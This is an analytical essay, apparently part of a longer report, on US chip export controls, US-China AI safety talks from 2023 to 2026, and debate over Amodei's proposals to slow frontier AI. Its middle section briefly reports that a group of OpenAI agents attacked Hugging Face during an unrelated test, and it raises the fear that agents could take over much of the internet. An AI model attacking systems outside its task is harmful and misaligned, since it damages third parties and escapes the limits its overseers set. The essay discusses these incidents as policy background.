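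The limit on rentals comes closest to what a safety regulator would need. To comply, a data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers and add up the compute it provides to them. Researchers had proposed customer checks and compute thresholds for safety rules, and thousands of companies may now learn to apply them.

But the rule applies these checks according to a customer's nationality, however careful or careless the customer is. An American company can rent a million chips without reaching the limit, while a Chinese company needs its provider to have a licence. A safety regulator would have to check every large developer and ask what it was doing with the chips. Biden's 2023 order had at least required American developers to report their largest training runs, and the November rule doesn't restore that requirement.

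## 2023–2026: US–China talks on AI risk while the controls were in force

Critics of the chip controls say the controls made it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on shared AI risks. The two governments have still reached several understandings about AI since October 2022, some within days of new restrictions. None required either country to slow its AI development or open its data centres to inspectors.

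| Meeting | The chip controls at the time | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Tightened the month before | Both signed a general declaration on AI risks |
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Tighter rules took effect two days later | Agreement to hold talks |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Washington reportedly considering controls on AI models | No agreement |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Controls on memory chips followed in December | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
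| Beijing, May 2026 | H200 sales to ten companies approved that month | Agreement to restart talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | No relief, though Xi wanted it | Plan for a channel to handle AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Limits on renting chips took effect that day | Understanding on human involvement in military decisions |

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* records that the US and China both signed the summit's declaration, which covered dangers such as cyberattacks and misuse of biotechnology. China took part even though BIS had just tightened its chip controls, closing the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800.

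Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping spoke for more than four hours in Woodside, California, and agreed to start talks on the risks of advanced AI. The fullest account of this period is a Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China policy (2026), based largely on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. It thanks Jake Sullivan, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, who all worked on the controls, and acknowledges that some interviewees may have exaggerated their achievements.

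The study still contains some evidence for the critics. In November 2022, Xi provisionally agreed to a private channel between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, but the two did not meet until May 2023. According to the study, the delay was due to the Chinese balloon that drifted over the United States, American arms sales to Taiwan, and the technology controls, so the controls probably helped delay contact by some months. Once the channel was working, Beijing's reaction to further restrictions in 2023 and 2024 was "comparatively subdued". Sullivan could use the channel to warn Wang about new measures and explain their limits.

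The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Washington ruled out bargaining over chips beforehand, with an American official telling reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The official also said the talks were not meant to promote any technical collaboration, which ruled out some of the most useful work on safety.

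Chhabra, a main architect of the controls, co-led the American delegation. The White House account, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024), records that the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, records a stern protest against American restrictions on AI, but also that both sides remained committed to what Biden and Xi had agreed. Neither account mentions a Chinese demand for chips as a condition of further talks.

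MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the stalemate mainly on who attended. They say Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. This explanation may be too simple, because China's delegation also included officials from its science and industry ministries. But if Beijing's negotiators mainly wanted to talk about restrictions that the Americans refused to discuss, disagreement over the controls took up time that the two sides could have spent on safety. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, expected the controls to remain contentious in any later talks.

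Helen Toner of CSET thought the real test of the Geneva talks would be whether they continued. They didn't, at least for the next two years. This could be evidence that the controls did lasting damage, but Beijing never publicly gave the controls as its reason for stopping. It had openly blamed an American policy when it suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

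### Lima and the long gap

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie study, this was the first time China had agreed with the United States on language about AI and nuclear arms control.

The Lima statement was useful but didn't require either side to give up much. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it wasn't a formal agreement, and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each already thought restraint was a good idea. The statement therefore shows that the controls didn't prevent an understanding that required little sacrifice, but it is weak evidence about whether they would prevent a more demanding one, such as a limit on training runs.

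The gap in official AI talks continued through 2025, even as Trump loosened the controls by allowing H20 sales to China and then agreeing to H200 sales. This is only weak evidence that the controls were not the main obstacle, because the two countries were also in a trade war that year and the new administration showed little interest in international rules for AI.

### The talks of 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of official talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to focus on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, seemed to want a broader agenda and urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", according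 to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Chips also came up around the summit. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described Washington's messages about them as inconsistent, and thought American officials were torn between keeping a technological lead and keeping access to the Chinese market. The new dialogue still went ahead without a settlement on chips.

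Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. Practical obstacles may have contributed to the delay. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that the two governments lacked the official machinery to develop and carry out agreements on AI.

The teams finally met in September and discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Xi didn't get them, but China still agreed to a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).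 This is the clearest sign that Beijing wanted looser controls but did not make them a condition for talking about safety.

Trump himself was an obstacle. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the issue of superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. The White House still promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue has taken place.

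The Shenzhen meeting in November was a harder test because the Commerce Department had restricted China's access to rented chips that week. Bessent said afterwards that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI.

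That understanding goes further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how much further is unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but then spoke of "major military actions", which might not. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. An understanding this vague would be hard to enforce even between friendly governments.

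### What the controls may have prevented

While the controls were in force, China signed a declaration, joined talks and agreed to two statements on military AI, so the charge that the controls closed off cooperation is not literally true. McGuire, who wants the controls tightened, argues that they don't preclude cooperation on safety.

But the critics' more modest claim is harder to dismiss. They say the two governments agreed only to things that required little of either, and that the controls may have ruled out more ambitious proposals before anyone made them. This is hard to check, because governments rarely disclose offers they decided not to make. The Carnegie study found that Beijing tended to see communication with Washington as a reward for good behaviour, and for a long time believed the technology controls were part of a campaign to undercut China's economy. A government that believes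 this has reason to suspect that an American proposal to limit training runs has the same purpose.

Export controls on AI models can also block technical cooperation directly. By July 2026, the US government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. There are good security reasons to restrict access, but the restrictions prevent Chinese researchers from helping to test one of the models most likely to worry them.

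The controls also cause diplomatic problems beyond the US and China. In July 2026, China launched an international AI organisation with 29 member countries and no major Western democracies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Countries that see AI safety as an excuse for export controls may be slower to support international rules, even if China is willing to talk.

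### Race language and its effect in China

Chinese experts have complained more about the idea of an AI race than about any particular chip rule. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued just before the Beijing summit that this idea rewards the wrong behaviour, increases mistrust and hides how much each country's AI development depends on the other's. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly argued that the harder each side seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become.

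Neither account gives an example of a Chinese safety proposal that failed because of American rhetoric. The most direct testimony still comes from the conference participant in Shanghai who said the American AI Action Plan had made life very hard for Chinese advocates of guardrails. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

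Advocates of AI safety in China may have lost influence, but they continued to speak publicly. Early in 2026, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI safety as a challenge for both countries just before the May summit.

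It also matters whether the export controls or the talk of a race did the damage, because Washington can change one without the other. When the administration published the Action Plan, which described AI as a race, it had just agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s to China again. It could also keep the controls and stop talking about a race, though Beijing might not believe the change of tone.

### Safety donors and unofficial talks

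Scientists and former officials from the two countries kept meeting throughout this period. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) reports that by April 2024 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been holding unofficial talks on AI and national security for five years, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. In May 2024, while the official delegations were in Geneva, another group of experts met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the Thailand meeting as a deeper exchange.

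Safety donors paid for some of this contact. In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists $100,000 for an AI dialogue run by Brookings and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.17 million for the Safe AI Forum, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*. The forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from several countries, though the grants were for its AI policy work in general. Open Philanthropy also gave the Carnegie Endowment $443,732 for research led by Matt Sheehan on international AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025).

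Open Philanthropy paid for both pressure on China and contact with it, though not in equal amounts. One of its gifts to RAND, which Jason Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, was $6 million, about five times the Safe AI Forum grants. It gave CSET more than $100 million. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because a conference costs much less than a research centre, and neither CSET nor RAND worked only on restricting China. IAPS worked on both pressure and contact, developing proposals for checking where chips are and suggesting subjects for unofficial talks with China in *Topics for Track IIs*.

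A donor could reasonably fund both the dialogues and work on the controls, since two rivals need ways to talk even when one is restricting the other. But the controls were binding rules, while the dialogues could only produce recommendations. If the controls harmed trust, a few conferences were unlikely to make up for it.

### Trading chips for safety

Some supporters of the controls think they could help diplomacy, because China wants better chips and Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for safety commitments. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to set up an international safety regime relied on similar bargaining power.

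Nobody is publicly known to have tried trading chip controls for commitments on AI safety. American officials refused to negotiate over chips in 2024, and Bessent kept the H200 limit separate from the military understanding in 2026. McGuire would like an agreement that places some limits on AI development in both countries, but wants to keep export controls out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a deal in which China gets more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open models, which anyone can download. They prefer Sheehan's idea of "parallel" steps, in which each country takes precautions for its own reasons and shares what it learns.

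If Washington offers concessions in exchange for safety measures, Beijing has a reason to hold back precautions it might otherwise have taken. Parallel steps avoid this problem, but they work only for measures that each country would want anyway. A government is unlikely to pause a valuable training run or admit foreign inspectors without getting something in return, so the case for using chips as leverage is strongest for the most important agreements.

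The Biden administration set a small precedent before Woodside when it agreed to remove a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List in exchange for help against the fentanyl trade. Chinese officials needed a concession they could show their superiors. American intelligence analysts judged the listing purely symbolic, so the administration gave up little. Shipments of the chemicals used to make fentanyl then fell noticeably.

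Advanced chips would be a much riskier thing to offer. Suppose the United States licensed 100,000 H200s in return for a year of shared safety testing, and China stopped sharing after six months. China would keep all the chips. If the United States instead licensed 25,000 each quarter, China would have only half of them when it stopped sharing. Renting chips would be safer still, because the provider could cut off access.

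Beijing might not trust a promise of access after the reversals of 2025. Its reluctance to let Chinese companies buy H200s also suggests that it would place little value on permission to buy more. Xi's request in September shows that he still wanted the controls eased, but perhaps for better chips or the machines to make them.

Trump has already used some of this leverage in his bargains over rare earths and Nvidia's revenue, neither of which included a commitment on AI safety.

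## 2026: chip controls become a condition for slowing down at home

Supporters of the chip controls had long said that a lead over China would give American developers time to be careful, but rarely said how much time developers needed or what they should do with it. In 2026 the argument became more specific. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies in democratic countries to slow down, and wrote that they could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China. On this view, stricter chip controls would let American companies take more care.

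### The July letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public letter. They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

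The letter mentions neither China nor export controls. It calls only for the option to slow down, and doesn't commit any company to using it.

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also calling for tighter export controls on China that month, because Chinese rivals were catching up by training on the answers of American models without permission. A person could consistently support both requests, since an international agreement might take years and a lead could be useful in the meantime. But the letter's approach depends on China's cooperation, and the controls make China less likely to cooperate.

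### Slowing down by the length of the lead

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei tried to combine the two approaches. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test unrelated to Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

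He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step deals with the race among American companies, which the simple case for chip controls leaves out. Amodei wanted all of them to slow down together, and noted that some agreements between competitors would be legal only with the government's help.

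Amodei argued that any slowdown in this second step is "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian governments, in the main passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slow down by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance over democracies.

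He therefore wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation. He thought these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months. If that is the real lead, the controls would have to delay China by at least another five months for American developers to slow down for a year without falling behind, and by at least another 17 months for a two-year slowdown.

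### The November proposals

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a possible law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

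He also supported three chip export bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticizes Anthropic, agreed that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries about losing control of AI, estimated how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median figures, which are very uncertain:

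| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also said it would delay one large training run by six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

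Even the longest of these delays is shorter than seven months. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, the United States could adopt Amodei's waiting period without any new chip controls and probably still be ahead of China. It would need tighter controls only for the longer slowdown he had discussed in September. But a politician who dislikes regulation could use the link to China to put off even the short waiting period until the controls were perfect.

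Lifland's more basic objection was that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would try to slow China down only if those talks failed, whereas Amodei wants to keep the chip controls in place while the two countries talk.

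Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to limit progress at home. In September Amodei considered capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but by November he preferred to block models that became too capable without matching safeguards. Lifland prefers the compute caps. Enforcing export controls gives officials some practice in measuring compute, which would help them enforce caps. That practice would help less with Amodei's rule, because judging whether a model is safe enough requires quite different skills.

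### What stricter enforcement could buy

Rhodium Group's December 2026 study gives the best available estimate of what new controls could add, and links them directly to Amodei's plan. It describes the view that if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely adopt them only if it also slows China.

The study compares two policies. Under the transactional one, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it would shut down smuggling and unapproved rentals and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The gap is the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies:

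| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China makes many more chips | Gap in 2030 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Without strict enforcement, the United States would have about six times as much compute as China in 2027. Raising that ratio to 12 would leave China with half as much compute, if the American total stayed the same. This would set China back seven months if its compute doubles every seven months, or a year if it doubles annually. Added to the present lead of about seven months, that would make the American lead between 14 and 19 months, within Amodei's range of one to two years.

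This is probably too optimistic, because Chinese models would fall back less than Chinese compute would. But strict enforcement could plausibly add several months, which is a lot compared with the delays in Lifland's table.

By 2030, American policy may matter less than China's own chip production. The gap is fivefold under strict enforcement if that production takes off, and also fivefold under the transactional policy if it doesn't. If strict enforcement causes the takeoff, the two policies could therefore lead to the same gap. Amodei would probably reply that the next three to five years matter most. His case for the controls is much stronger if the dangerous period comes in 2027 than in 2032.

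Under the transactional policy, Washington could cut off the chips that Chinese companies rented from American providers, an advantage the ratio doesn't show.

Parrack (2026) makes a more confident case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Parrack argues that having about nine times China's AI compute is worth more to America than a few months' lead in research. Once AI does most of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could slow down for a while and still move faster than its rival later.

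Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't. For example, if four American companies split nine units of compute equally and China pooled its one unit, each American company would have 2.25 times as much as China, a much smaller lead than nine to one. American companies would also have to keep buying chips during the slowdown, which would make it harder to persuade China that they were serious about slowing down.

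### Beijing's answer

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The foreign ministry was milder, urging countries to cooperate and avoid scaremongering and confrontation (ChinaTechNews, *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI*, 2026).

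*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports the views that several Chinese experts gave the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, thought Amodei's plan contradicted itself, because it sought China's help in slowing AI while restricting China's access to chips, computing power and models to widen America's lead. This is a fair description of the plan's main diplomatic weakness, since China would be agreeing to stay behind if it agreed to slow down on these terms.

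Amodei could answer, with some support, that countries often negotiate while competing. Less than two weeks after the essay, China agreed to set up a channel with the United States for reporting AI incidents. But that agreement didn't require China to slow down, so it provides little evidence about whether Beijing would accept the third step of Amodei's plan.

Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that China's leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if they believed the United States was about to gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage. A twelvefold gap in compute would therefore give American companies more time only if Beijing tolerated it.

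Bauschard also noticed that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes that governments will be able to control it and use it as a weapon. Both fears can be reasonable, because AI might stay controllable for long enough to win a war. But the fear of losing control is a reason to involve China in safety work, while the fear of AI as a weapon is a reason to keep China as far behind as possible.

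### Who gains from the plan

Several critics thought the plan served Anthropic's interests too well. Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern was genuine, but argued that all the proposals helped a company that was leading the race and preparing to go public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who had earlier criticised the idea of an AI race, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone could download.

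Anthropic has a commercial interest in the chip controls. They limit how much compute its Chinese competitors can use, and may leave more chips for American buyers. A ban on distillation would protect its models from imitation. Shultz described distillation as a commercial problem that Amodei was presenting as a security threat. That is slightly overstated, because distillation also shortens the lead that Amodei's slowdown depends on, but a ban would benefit Anthropic even if nobody slowed down.

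The domestic proposals are harder to explain by self-interest. A waiting period would hold back the leading company at least as much as its rivals, and a government that could block training runs could block Anthropic's. Anthropic has also given up some business over China. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee in December that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to refuse customers anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by companies based in China or other restricted places.

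Karpf was also sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks, but a company can send away evaluators it has invited. The evaluators would also earn far less than the people they were checking, and might hope the company would hire them. The November essay proposes a law requiring evaluators at every leading company, which partly answers these objections but doesn't solve the problem of pay.

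Another complaint, from Shultz, was that Amodei had implied without evidence that Chinese developers didn't care about losing control of AI. Amodei's own essay makes it harder to argue that American developers are more careful, because the worst incident it describes happened at OpenAI, and it mentions similar but less severe ones at Anthropic. If American companies are no more careful than Chinese ones, a longer American lead makes AI safer only when it comes with rules like those Amodei proposed in November.

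### Was the earlier time used?

In late 2025, after the 2022 chip controls had been in force for three years, Ben Buchanan, who helped design them, told ChinaTalk that a lead earns "zero points" if nobody uses it.

There is some evidence that people used the time. Governments set up institutes to test advanced models, and the leading companies published safety policies. California passed a safety law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York followed with a similar bill. In 2026 the heads of AI companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged steps like the embedded evaluators. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI paused training its most capable models that September. Anthropic started working with embedded evaluators and adopted its two-week waiting period.

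These steps don't show that the lead over China was decisive. Governments founded the first institutes in response to ChatGPT and the models that followed it, and would probably have done so even if China had been closer behind. The pauses and waiting periods came only in the second half of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. There is little public evidence that any company held back a model before then because the chip controls had given it enough of a lead to do so.

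The evidence on the other side is stronger. California's earlier and tougher bill failed in 2024, after opponents campaigned against it, warning that it would help China. Trump revoked the federal requirement to report large training runs. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, by its own figures. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at the leading companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down.

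Amodei's argument that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense is a possible defence of this record. Models then couldn't act in the world or deceive people in any serious way, so he thought studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are much more useful to study. If he is right, failing to use a lead in 2023 was no great loss, provided the lead still exists now that researchers know what to do with it.

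The American lead still seems to exist. Chinese models were about as far behind in 2026 as they had been on average since 2023. In that sense, most of the time gained from the controls is still available, and American companies could use those months to work on safety during a slowdown in 2027.

But some of the work had to start before better models arrived. Chip companies might need up to four years to develop hardware that measures how customers use their chips, and new laws and inspectors also take years. Governments could have started on all of this in 2022. The people who signed the July letter asked for tools that might have been nearly ready if officials had put as much effort into them as into keeping chips out of China.

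### Attacks from the other side

Jacobin accused the safety movement in 2023 of being too hostile to China, but by 2026 critics on the right were accusing it of helping China win. Writing in the British magazine UnHerd, Leavy (2026) called Amodei's proposal a gift to China and agreed with Trump's declaration that whoever won AI would win. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) introduced Amodei as "the effective altruist" and suggested that he was the most annoying chief executive in the country.

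The objection has some force, because if American companies slow down and the chip controls then fail, the United States will have given up some of its lead for nothing. That fear is realistic, since Washington changed the controls often in 2025. Amodei's plan partly allows for this by making the slowdown depend on the lead, but the lead is uncertain, and companies might find out too late that they had lost it.

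Trump also played down the calls for regulation, saying that the United States was already ahead of China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, made the most personal attack. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November over the Megaspeed scandal, Sacks questioned reports that an executive there was a Chinese spy. Rhodium Group reports that he presented Huang's resignation as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies and suspected them of acting partly because Huang supported open-source AI.

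But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others with no connection to the safety movement also wanted action against Megaspeed. Amodei's September essay cited Bessent's view that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. So Sacks's charge didn't describe everyone who backed the controls, and the administration tightened them anyway.

The administration's divisions point to a problem for anyone who supports the controls for safety reasons. Bessent and Amodei both want to keep China behind, but they may not agree on what to do with the lead. A government can accept Amodei's advice on chips and reject most of his advice on slowing down. That is roughly what had happened by early December 2026, when the controls were stricter than a year before but his waiting period was still a proposal.

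Congress may change this. Democrats won both houses in November, and Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing broad AI legislation for 2027. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### From the network to Anthropic

Some of the people who built the safety-funded work on China now have ties to Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the White House, where he was a main architect of the chip controls, and then to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it was funding CSET, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, was briefly one of the trustees who oversee Anthropic, but gave up the role in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Dustin Moskovitz and the former chair of the National Security Commission on AI, Eric Schmidt, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

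In his Senate testimony, Chhabra said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He also criticised the Biden administration, in which he had served, for acting too slowly. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic takes the same view of chips and partly credits export controls for the American lead in compute.

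It is more likely that Anthropic hired Chhabra because he already held these views than that he adopted them for his employer's sake. He had proposed using China's dependence on foreign chips as leverage in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and was working on the controls long before the company had much business to protect.

A former official who says that the controls are working still has a conflict of interest, because he is judging his own policy and speaking for a company that benefits from it. Senators can learn a lot from someone who knows the rules so well, but his support shouldn't count as independent evidence that the controls made AI safer. Anthropic's claims about how quickly Chinese companies are catching up shouldn't count as independent evidence either, and outsiders can only partly check them because the company holds much of the data on distillation.

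The overlap also makes it harder for the donors to defend their early grants. Open Philanthropy funded CSET to give the government advice that no company had paid for. The advice on chips may have been as independent as the foundation intended, but by 2026 Anthropic, one of the richest AI companies, was making much the same argument through one of the same people. Sacks and Beijing could both call the safety case for chip controls a business strategy, and Anthropic's best reply would be to slow down in ways that cost it money.
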